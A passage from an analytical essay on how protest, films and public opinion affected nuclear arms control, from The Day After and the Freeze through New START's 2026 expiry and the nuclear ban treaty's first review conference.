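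David Patterson, a historian who edited the US government's published diplomatic records, made a broader objection at the Wilson Center. He considered the movement only one of several important influences on leaders who were mostly pragmatic. The timing of events can't be used to test this claim, because a mixture of causes is compatible with almost any sequence. But it is probably true, and it counts against Wittner's conclusion that nuclear arms control resulted "primarily" from a citizens' campaign.

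### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62% of the televisions in use tuned to it. Others put the audience at just over 80 million. Even the lower figure is more than a third of the US population, so the film is an unusually good test of the effects of public awareness.

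Many people expected the television film *The Day After* to turn Americans against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples of Americans just before and just after the broadcast and did not find the large shift in attitudes that had been expected. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked about a wider range of reactions, including how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help to prevent it. They objected that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact. Polls about arms control policy would not show, for example, whether people were thinking about nuclear war more often.

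The film also came after public fear had begun to fall. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell used 1980s survey data to show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982. By late 1983, viewers had already seen two years of marches, referendums and bestselling books on the subject, so perhaps most of the people the film could have alarmed were already worried.

The film may have mattered more because Reagan saw it. He watched it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, says that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. He quotes Reagan's diary, in which the president called the film "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed".

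The rest of the diary entry, which Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* prints, makes a reversal seem less likely. Reagan wrote that his own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. He could hold that view and still support every weapon he had supported the day before. Maar adds that Reagan wanted his secretary of state, George Shultz, to appear on television after the broadcast and say that the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Reagan's staff prepared a list of 26 responses, with the message that his policies were the best way to avoid such a war.

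The film may still have strengthened a fear Reagan already had. But he saw it in the same weeks as a tense NATO exercise and reports that Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack, so nobody can say how much the film contributed to the milder speech in January.

### Talks and arsenals

Knopf concludes that protest influences whether and when governments negotiate, and sometimes which subject they put first. Eisenhower had favoured his own "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology, but protest in the United States and abroad persuaded his administration that it had to give priority to a test ban. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details, though they could later help a president get a treaty through the Senate.

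The case studies, the statistical test and the recollections of officials who disliked the protesters all support that claim. The claim is modest, though, because a government can enter talks to gain an advantage or calm its critics. According to recent scholarship described in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Washington used even the SALT talks of the 1970s far more competitively than earlier writers had thought.

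There is much less evidence that protest limited the size of arsenals. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, the protesters' main complaint, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. In the 1980s, according to Peterson, Reagan's build-up continued unabated despite the Freeze. Reagan's first budget plan would have raised military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. The world's stockpile of warheads began to shrink only after 1986, when the Freeze had already faded.

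Protest may have prevented some increases in nuclear arsenals, which would not show up in a count of warheads. The neutron bomb was a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, and Wittner credits public opposition with stopping Reagan from deploying it in Europe. Congress also funded the deployment of only 50 MX missiles, although President Carter had planned 200. But members of Congress had other objections to the MX, above all that nobody could find a convincing way to protect it from attack.

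The INF Treaty is the best evidence that protest affected the weapons themselves, since it eliminated almost 2,700 missiles on terms close to those of the zero option. European protesters had helped to prompt that offer in 1981, though the US officials who wrote it were counting on the Soviets to refuse. It became a treaty only after Mikhail Gorbachev, a Soviet leader nobody had expected, came to power. The treaty did not cover long-range weapons, which made up most of both arsenals.

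## How public attention to nuclear weapons fell after 1991

Anti-nuclear groups never regained the size they had in the early 1980s. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had 110,000 members in 1983 and 32,000 by the mid-2000s, according to The Independent's *CND membership booms after nuclear U-turn*. The London School of Economics estimates that about 300,000 people attended CND's biggest demonstration, in London's Hyde Park in October 1983. In May 2010, campaigners gathered in New York while governments reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Public Mobilization for a Nuclear-Free World* puts their largest turnout at about 15,000, in a city where nearly a million people had rallied in 1982.

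These comparisons start from an unusual peak. The Independent later reported that CND had only about 4,500 members in 1980, before the dispute over missiles in Europe. In the 2000s, even after shrinking, it was still seven times that size.

Protest also revived when a government did something visible. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, and people in several countries boycotted French wine. France stopped in January 1996 after six of its eight planned tests, and that September it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The protests may have shortened the series, but they probably didn't cause France to sign, because Chirac had promised from the start to do so after a final series. Page and Ogilvie-White's 2014 policy brief *Living with the Bomb* mentions another revival in New York in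 2005, sixty years after Hiroshima. In Britain, CND reported a 300% rise in new members in 2006, when the government was planning to replace its Trident nuclear submarines. Some of them may have joined because the prime minister had also just backed new nuclear power stations.

Media coverage is harder to measure. Narang (2021) said in *New Research Program Analyzes Public Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons* that the weapons had "fallen through the cracks of public consciousness", but he gave no count of articles or broadcasts. Polling frequency is an indirect sign. Pollsters asked about nuclear weapons much more often during the Cold War, according to Pelopidas (2017) in *The Next Generation(s) of Europeans Facing Nuclear Weapons*.

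### Concern outlasted the protests

*Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* (2022) compares six American surveys from 1993 to 2003, which provide the most consistent figures for the years just after the Cold War. Respondents rated the risks from other countries' nuclear weapons and from nuclear terrorism. On a combined scale from 0 to 10, the average varied by only 0.34 over the decade, stayed well above the midpoint, and ended at 6.52. The series began after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it can't show how far fear fell from its peak in the early 1980s.

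Americans did change their views about which countries posed a threat. By 2003, only 21% rated the threat from Russia's nuclear weapons as high, compared with 42% for China's. Americans also worried less about their own arsenal. Their combined rating of dangers such as accidents and unauthorised use fell from 6.06 to 4.93.

The first of these surveys, of 1,301 members of the public, shows how people could feel safer and more worried at once. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994), in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, reported that a majority thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war more likely. But on average, respondents thought the chance had risen for nuclear wars between other countries and, by a small margin, had fallen for those involving the United States.

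Later polls also found widespread concern about nuclear weapons. In Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), 53% of Americans expected terrorists to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon by 2050. Terrorism and nuclear weapons have typically topped the list of threats to the country in Gallup's polls of Americans since 2004 (Gallup, 2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Americans concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States rose from 60% to 71% in a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

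Concern about nuclear war was still common, but it was rarely a priority. An Ipsos pollster told The Hill (2022) that nuclear war was "kind of an abstract fear" compared with worrying about paying for petrol.

### Why attention fell

The success of arms control best explains when the anti-nuclear movement began to shrink. According to The Independent, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) declined when the superpowers began disarmament talks in the mid-1980s, several years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The test-ban movement had also faded after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Page and Ogilvie-White think the public is too easily satisfied, since underground tests continued under the treaty.

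The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Neither decision led to a large protest movement, though we would expect one if protests had shrunk because arms control was succeeding.

The most obvious explanation is that people felt less threatened, and the surveys partly support it. Americans became less afraid of a war with Moscow and of an accident with an American weapon, the two dangers that had most directly involved their own government. They remained afraid of nuclear terrorism and of new nuclear states, but these fears give people less reason to protest against their own country's arsenal. Fear of a terrorist bomb may lead people to want better border checks, and fear of North Korea may lead them to want a strong deterrent. Between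 1993 and 2003, Americans also came to rate nuclear weapons as more important to US influence, with the average rating rising from 6.10 to 6.74 out of 10.

Protest against nuclear weapons didn't grow much after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, even though the invasion revived the fear of Russia while arms control was failing. So feeling safe and having working treaties can't have been the only things holding protest back. Fear may even have worked against disarmament. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* refers to recent research suggesting that people may support nuclear weapons more when they feel at greater risk.

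Other issues may have drawn public attention away from nuclear weapons. In November 1991, *Where Next for CND?* (Anderson, 1991) reported that the Gulf War and quarrels among anti-war groups had pushed CND to the margins. *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (Gross) argues that wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, along with pandemics, AI and climate change, now crowd out nuclear risk. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because the Freeze reached its height during the recession of 1982, when people had plenty of other worries.

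Funding cuts came too late to have started the decline. Gross puts charitable funding for reducing nuclear risk at $40–50 million a year and expects it to fall further, because the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 30% of the total, left the field in 2024. CND had lost most of its members long before then. Foundations probably cut their funding partly because nuclear weapons were getting less attention, and the cuts now make it harder to revive that attention.

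Professional advocates may also have taken over from mass groups. Gross describes how arms control scholars kept their funding through the 1990s and 2000s by turning to nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries getting the bomb. Some experts therefore stayed active after mass protest declined, but that doesn't show that they displaced the mass groups. At CND, at least, staff and membership seem to have grown together. It agreed to increase its staff by half in 2006, when new members were joining.

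Pelopidas, writing before 2022, offered an explanation that fits the years since then better than most of these. He found that young Europeans were concerned about nuclear weapons but felt unable to affect what governments did with them. People who feel powerless may not protest, however frightened they are. There is no comparable survey from the early 1980s to show whether the marchers of that time felt more powerful.

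### What people know and want

In February 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation surveyed 1,133 American adults. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner reported in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* that 30% called themselves at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy and 20% with what the weapons cost. Respondents rated their own knowledge and were not tested on it. Six in ten were interested in learning more, but only 15% were very interested.

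About two in ten Americans wanted to be more involved in influencing nuclear policy, 39% wanted to stay as involved as they were, 6% wanted to be less involved, and 34% did not want to be involved at all. Yet 62% thought the American people should have at least a fair amount of influence on the policy, so many evidently believe in public influence without wanting to exercise it themselves.

Among those who didn't want more involvement, a quarter said it was because they felt they had too little influence to make a difference, 22% because they needed to know more, and 17% because they lacked the time. More information might bring in some of them, but it wouldn't help those who feel they have too little influence.

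Voting was the most popular way to act. Of all respondents, 69% would vote for a candidate who shared their views on nuclear policy, 29% would contact an official, and 21% would go to a political event, rally or protest. Respondents who would vote for such a candidate might still base their vote on other issues.

The evidence on basic knowledge is patchy. Common Dreams cites a 2010 survey of people from their teens to their thirties in which 59% of Americans and 43% of Britons knew that their own country had nuclear weapons. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found that strong majorities in both countries now know this. The increase may partly come from including older people, so it isn't clear that knowledge has improved. Fialho's *Measuring public knowledge on nuclear weapons in the post-Cold War* says that researchers had mostly neglected the question, and it uses surveys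 of more than 6,000 people in eight European countries, in 2018 and again in 2019, to develop a proper measure.

In the summer of 2015, Pelopidas surveyed 10,455 people aged 14 to 30 in all 28 countries then in the European Union. Of these, 32% denied that having nuclear weapons makes a country vulnerable. The rest accepted that it does, either because such a country becomes a target or because deterrence requires vulnerability. Pelopidas concluded that ignorance about nuclear weapons was less widespread than many people assume, except about past occasions when countries came close to using them.

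Pelopidas also found that support for nuclear policy was below 30% in every country with a representative sample. He counted people as supporters only if they felt safer because of the weapons, were satisfied with the policies carried out in their name, and accepted the dangers of having the weapons. Someone who reluctantly tolerates a nuclear arsenal would not count, so the result doesn't mean that over 70% are opposed. He recruited respondents through apps and websites, and he acknowledges that this favoured people comfortable with technology and keen to give their views.

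His later polls covered nine countries: France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, five countries that host American ones, and Poland and Sweden. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, he found no increase in support for nuclear weapons between 2019 and 2024, even though Russia invaded Ukraine during that time. Most people still felt powerless. They also underestimated how many of their fellow citizens favoured disarmament, which could discourage them from speaking up.

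Polls in Russia from 2023 gave conflicting results. Re: Russia cites one in which 86% called the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine unacceptable under any circumstances, another in which 74% firmly rejected it, and a third in which one in three thought it could be justified. Answers on this subject depend heavily on wording, and Russians may also be guarded with pollsters in wartime.

### The nuclear winter experiment

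Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge, tested whether information about nuclear winter changes what people want their government to do. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), he polled 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each national sample saw infographics about the climate effects of a nuclear war. Everyone then read a fictional news report in which Russia attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and said how the West should respond.

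Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among American participants who saw the infographics than among those who didn't, and 13% lower among British participants, according to CSER's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks*. The difference was 36% among Democrats and 33% among Conservatives, whose parties were then in power.

These falls are almost certainly relative rather than in percentage points, because *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* (2023) reports that fewer than one in five people in either country supported retaliation. If 18% of the American comparison group supported it, a 16% fall would leave about 15%. A difference of three percentage points between groups of 750 could easily be due to chance. The falls among party supporters are larger but come from smaller groups.

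The experiment also measured opinion just after people had seen the infographics, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week or made anyone more likely to contact a politician. The report had not gone through peer review (ScienceAlert, 2023). The experiment is weak evidence that telling people about nuclear winter would change policy, though Ingram may well be right that few people know much about it.

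### Attempts at revival

Former officials led the most prominent attempt to put nuclear disarmament back on the agenda. In January 2007 George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. Shultz and Kissinger had been secretaries of state, Perry had been secretary of defense, and Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Global Zero, an international campaign to eliminate all nuclear arsenals in phases, launched in December 2008. In April 2009 President Obama committed the United States to the same goal in a speech in Prague.

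Page and Ogilvie-White credit the four statesmen with re-energising the debate about nuclear weapons, but cite no measured change in public opinion. No poll seems to have compared opinion before and after Global Zero or the Prague speech either. The available figures suggest broad but shallow support. In December 2008, 77% of Americans favoured an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but only 39% favoured it strongly. In April 2010, a year after Obama's speech, a large majority still wanted abolition, but 87% thought it unrealistic. The disappointing turnout in New York came the following month.

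Obama and the Russian president signed New START in April 2010, and the Senate approved it that December. Obama had promised such a treaty in his Prague speech, but a more cautious president might have wanted one too, because the previous treaty was due to expire in December 2009.

More recent campaigns have aimed at ordinary people. Back from the Brink, which began in 2017, asks American towns, cities and states to pass resolutions for disarmament and for limits on the president's power to order a nuclear strike. Dozens have done so, but the resolutions don't bind the federal government. The president still has sole authority to launch, and the United States is running seven programmes to modernise its nuclear forces, according to Truthout's *Threat of Nuclear War Is Rising*.

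The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn co-founded, works through popular culture. NTI's *The Critical Mass Project* describes opinion research, online campaigns and a pledge for actors, directors and writers. Under "Results", it lists a shift in American political incentives towards arms control but gives no measurement. The shift looks like something the project hopes to achieve.

Films have reached far more people than any of these campaigns. Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the wartime bomb laboratory, opened in July 2023. In *Most Americans don't know much about nuclear weapons*, Smeltz and Weiner (2023) used its release to ask whether Americans were ready to engage with nuclear weapons again. Their survey dated from five months before the film opened, so it can't show the film's effect.

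*Oppenheimer* brought attention to people in New Mexico who lived downwind of the first nuclear test, which may have helped their campaign for compensation. In 2025 Congress renewed a programme that compensates people harmed by nuclear testing and uranium mining. The measure had repeatedly stalled, and Gross attributes the renewal to years of pressure from the affected communities. If he is right, it is a recent case of public pressure changing nuclear policy, though it concerned past injuries, not present weapons. The communities also had identifiable victims and a specific demand, which most disarmament campaigns lack.

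Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, about a missile heading for the United States, reached Netflix in October 2025. In a YouGov poll the next month, 46% of Americans thought their country was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025). This doesn't show that the film increased fear of nuclear war, because there is no matching poll from before its release, as researchers had for *The Day After*.

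### The end of New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Gross points out that this left the two countries with no formal limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972.

In a YouGov poll that NTI and another advocacy group commissioned, 91% of Americans polled said the United States should negotiate a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits, as did 89% of those who had voted for President Trump. NTI campaigns for arms control, and respondents give up little by favouring limits that bind both sides, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

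Very few people pressed for what they said they wanted, and no marches came close to those of the 1980s. Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, had told Truthout the previous summer that members of Congress said their constituents almost never mentioned nuclear weapons to them. She wants a stronger movement, so she isn't neutral, but her account fits the survey in which only two in ten Americans wanted to be more involved.

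In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired with no replacement ready, he said he wanted a new and better one instead.

The American government therefore let the limits lapse against the stated wishes of nine in ten of its citizens. This would fit the view that a preference has little influence when almost nobody ranks it highly or acts on it. Protest might not have saved the treaty, however. Russia had stopped taking part in 2023, and American voters couldn't make it resume inspections, though they might have pressed Trump to accept Putin's offer. New START had also come into force without a mass movement behind it, and officials faced very little public pressure either when they made the treaty or when they let it end.

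## How campaigners and survivors helped to bring about the nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, long after mass attention to nuclear weapons had faded, 122 governments voted at the United Nations to ban them. Each party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use the weapons, or to let another country station them on its territory, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Survivors of nuclear explosions and several hundred organisations worked for the treaty with governments that had no nuclear weapons. They did so without crowds like those that marched in the 1980s.

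### From the World Court to the UN vote

In the 1980s Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in New Zealand, began asking governments to take the legality of nuclear weapons to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Private citizens can't put a question to the court, but some UN bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion, which is not binding. Groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists took up the idea in 1992 as the World Court Project. They collected more than three million signed declarations against the weapons and lobbied diplomats to vote for requesting an opinion. The World Health Organization requested one in 1993, and the UN General Assembly did so in 1994.

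The court refused the health organisation's request because the question fell outside that organisation's remit, but it answered the General Assembly's in July 1996. It advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, which passed on the president's casting vote. They were unanimous that states had a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to complete the negotiations. No government gave up a warhead as a result, but the campaigners had found a way to use the votes of governments without nuclear weapons.

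*What arguments motivate citizens to demand nuclear disarmament?* (Harrington, Gheorghe and Fink, 2017) traces the nuclear ban treaty's approach to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In both cases, campaigners used evidence of the weapons' inhumane effects to change how governments saw them. Sympathetic governments then agreed a treaty despite resistance from the United States and Russia, hoping that the stigma would affect even countries that did not join.

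One weakness of the comparison is that an army can replace landmines with other weapons, whereas governments that rely on nuclear weapons regard them as the final guarantee of their survival. Even the landmine ban has proved fragile, as five NATO members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) moved to leave it in 2025.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) formed in 2007 as a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Many governments without nuclear weapons were also frustrated by very slow progress on specific steps that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed on in 1995 and 2000, such as ratifying a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 2010 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said he found it difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with humanitarian law. His organisation had been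 a major force behind the two earlier bans, and diplomats could not easily dismiss it as a protest group.

Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear explosions in March 2013. Harrington and colleagues say it brought together 128 governments, as well as UN bodies and campaigners. Mexico and Austria hosted two more in 2014. Experts presented evidence about what nuclear war would do to health, the environment and the climate, and the agenda grew to include the harm from past tests and the risk of accidents. At the end of its conference in Vienna, Austria pledged to work towards closing the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 100 governments later endorsed the pledge.

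In October 2016 a UN committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations on a ban. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, chaired the talks in 2017. The ICRC's *Catching up with the curve* (2022) names Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and Thailand among the most active governments. Honduras became the fiftieth country to ratify the treaty in October 2020, and it came into force on 22 January 2021, as NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records.

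These governments paid for conferences, invited the speakers and chose where to negotiate. The UN's permanent forum for disarmament talks works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can block it. The governments instead chose a conference under General Assembly rules, where each country has one vote and a majority can adopt a treaty, so the nuclear-armed states could boycott the talks but could not stop them.

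Because the campaign relied on willing governments, it was also vulnerable to changes of government. Norway, the first host, voted against the 2016 resolution under a new coalition. Sweden voted for the treaty but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024.

It is hard to say how much of this ICAN caused, since Austria and Mexico had their own reasons to be impatient and might have sought a ban without a campaign. Citizens' influence is clearer in the Netherlands. Dutch campaigners gathered over 40,000 signatures for a national ban, which obliged parliament to debate it, and parliament then pressed a reluctant government to take part in the treaty negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to do so, but its government's policy did not change, and it cast the only vote against the finished treaty.

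### Survivors as experts

Specialists in missiles, targeting and deterrence had long dominated official discussion of nuclear weapons. The humanitarian conferences focused on what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help them afterwards. Doctors, relief workers and survivors knew more about these questions than strategists did.

Survivors had spoken in official settings before. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki addressed the International Court of Justice in 1995 as part of Japan's delegation, although the Japanese government distanced itself from their view that nuclear weapons were illegal. In Vienna in 2014 and at the 2017 negotiations, delegates heard from Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. They also heard from Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal Australian who was a small child when Britain began testing nuclear weapons in South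 Australia.

Their influence is visible in the treaty. Its preamble mentions the suffering of the *hibakusha* (the Japanese term for survivors of the atomic bombings) and of people harmed by nuclear tests, and recognises that testing has disproportionately affected indigenous peoples. Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that parties must help victims and clean up contaminated land. Survivors of tests could speak about both needs from experience, and a treaty written only by specialists in warhead counts might well have left out these obligations.

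The practice continued at the second meeting of the treaty's parties in 2023, where scientists and members of communities affected by nuclear tests both spoke, as World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* describes. At the 2026 review conference, Vietnam's ambassador wanted efforts to raise awareness to put "science and survivor testimony front and centre", according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

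ICAN received the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and for its efforts to achieve a treaty banning them. Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, received the 2024 prize for its work towards a world without nuclear weapons and for using witness testimony to show that they must never be used again.

Survivors' testimony about the horror of a nuclear attack can't settle the argument over deterrence, because supporters of deterrence already agree that using the weapons would be inhumane. As Harrington and colleagues point out, the two sides disagree about how to prevent their use. Hearing a survivor may convince one person that the weapons should be abolished and another that a strong arsenal is needed so that nobody dares to attack. Governments that relied on deterrence could therefore listen respectfully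 to survivors and keep their policies.

### How firmly Americans support a ban

The treaty's supporters hoped that public opinion would eventually push nuclear-armed democracies towards it. They had some basis for this in the United States, where most people favour disarmament in principle. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how well that support would survive opposition from the US government, which had been trying to discredit the treaty since 2017.

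Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) ran a survey experiment on the nuclear ban treaty with a national sample of 1,219 Americans. A control group saw no criticism of the treaty. Others saw one of three government arguments against it, or a negative cue from a social group. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no serious errors and reported the size of each effect.

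| Cue | Argument against joining | Fall in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | 19.1 |
| Security | The United States needs the weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | 17.0 |
| Group | Other people oppose the treaty | 10.4 |
| Norms | The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8.4 |

In the control group, 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining the treaty, or roughly 65% overall. A fall of 17 to 19 points after a single official message would leave slightly less than half in favour. The two smaller effects are less certain. The norms result is of borderline statistical significance, and the group effect falls to 8 points under a different classification of people's party loyalties.

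Democrats responded most to the argument about weak institutions and Republicans to the one about security. The security argument had a much larger effect on women (27.6 points) than on men (7.5), although the groups were small.

None of the messages had much effect on people's opposition to nuclear weapons. Many respondents evidently still wanted a world without these weapons but no longer supported the treaty as a way to achieve it. Herzog and colleagues doubt that a majority would support immediate disarmament.

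The experiment may exaggerate how fragile support is, because respondents heard no reply from campaigners and many probably knew little about the treaty beforehand. But in a real debate, an American president could repeat the criticism for months. Political leaders sway opinions that people hold loosely, so a campaign that depends on polls showing wide support should expect to lose some of that support as soon as the government objects.

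ICAN's arguments may not be the best ones for drawing citizens in either. Harrington and colleagues set out to explain why so few people act on their support for disarmament, and compared six arguments for it:

- Terrorists could get a nuclear weapon, and no threat of retaliation would deter them.
- Some governments may be too irrational to deter.
- The weapons themselves create the danger of nuclear war.
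- Nuclear weapons are immoral.
- Accidents are inevitable in such complex systems.
- Arsenals impose heavy costs now, on budgets, health and the environment.

They favour the argument that nuclear weapons already use up public money and harm people. Fear motivates people only while an attack seems imminent, and it can also increase support for deterrence. The moral argument also depends on people imagining a future loss. But by the mid-1990s the United States had already spent $5.8 trillion on nuclear weapons and exploded nearly a thousand nuclear devices on its own territory. Money spent on warheads is not available for schools or social care, and people who live near a contaminated weapons plant are already living with the harm.

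This essay has no survey or experiment of its own, so its conclusion is a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the success of New Mexico's downwinders, who won compensation for harm already done, and Friedman's finding that people give priority to dangers they consider unfair. But people who object to the cost of an arsenal may be satisfied with a cheaper one, and those who object to contamination may be satisfied with a clean-up. There is also no reason to expect the same argument to persuade every audience. The humanitarian case persuaded diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons, who had nothing to give up by accepting it.

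### The dispute over results

Supporters say the treaty has created a legal norm. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear weapon ban* claims that the treaty fills "a significant gap in international law", because earlier treaties had banned chemical and biological weapons outright but not nuclear ones. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, however, so the norm has to influence the others through stigma. The G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, gave some sign of this in November 2022, when it declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats. Russia's threats over Ukraine were probably the main reason for the statement, though the parties' declaration may have affected its wording.

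Campaigners also count divestment as a success. In January 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Divestment may embarrass these companies, but governments pay for the weapons, and other investors can buy the shares.

The treaty's most practical result is help for victims. At its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, the parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of aid. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reported that they put off creating an international trust fund. They set up a committee to work on one, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) noted that long-term funding was unresolved. The countries that carried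 out most of the more than 2,000 test explosions are outside the treaty and have no obligation to contribute to the programme.

Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, argued that the conference had influenced Britain and France anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France expanded its compensation law during the conference, though neither measure limits either country's arsenal. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and French Polynesians had campaigned on these issues for decades, and France first passed a compensation law in 2010, before the treaty existed.

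Critics reply that the treaty has not removed any warheads. By the end of the conference it had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, just over half the world's countries, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined or sent observers. Growth has also slowed. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) counted 99 countries that had signed or joined by late September 2025, so only two more signed or joined in the next 14 months. The president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that over 12,000 warheads remained and that he expected the total to rise, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

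The parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in their declaration, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also called for human control over nuclear weapons as AI enters command systems. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) quotes Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided, as saying that the treaty's norms were already affecting nuclear-armed states. His claim would be more convincing if any of those states had changed its forces or doctrine and given the treaty as a reason.

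Critics also say the treaty puts pressure only on democracies. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in London or Paris, but Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that in some nuclear-armed states they would risk persecution. If the pressure worked, it might disarm only the democracies. So far it has had little effect even on them. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's parties in 2022, but no NATO member observed the 2026 conference.

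Opponents also feared that a ban would weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty had a review conference in the spring of 2026, and *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (Hossain, 2026) described non-proliferation efforts in June as stalled. But the treaty had problems before the ban. Its members failed to agree at the 2015 review over the Middle East, and again at the 2022 review over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

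Japan is the strongest evidence against the idea that public support will bring democracies into the treaty. A survey by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons found that 75% of Japanese people supported the treaty. In an interview for Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *75% of Japan’s public backs TPNW, in poll by U.S. researchers* (2021), Herzog predicted that the government would not be able to deflect public opinion. More than five years later, Japan has still not joined the treaty and continues to rely on American nuclear protection.

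Organised non-specialists worked through willing governments to put a nuclear ban on the international agenda, and it became law for the countries that accepted it. They succeeded where countries without nuclear weapons had enough votes to decide, but they had far less influence over governments that have the weapons or rely on an ally's. Survivors spoke at the treaty's 2026 review conference, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and several opposition members of Japan's parliament attended, according to Jiji Press's Japanese report, *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. The Japanese government did not even send an observer.

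## Does awareness make governments prepare for rare disasters?

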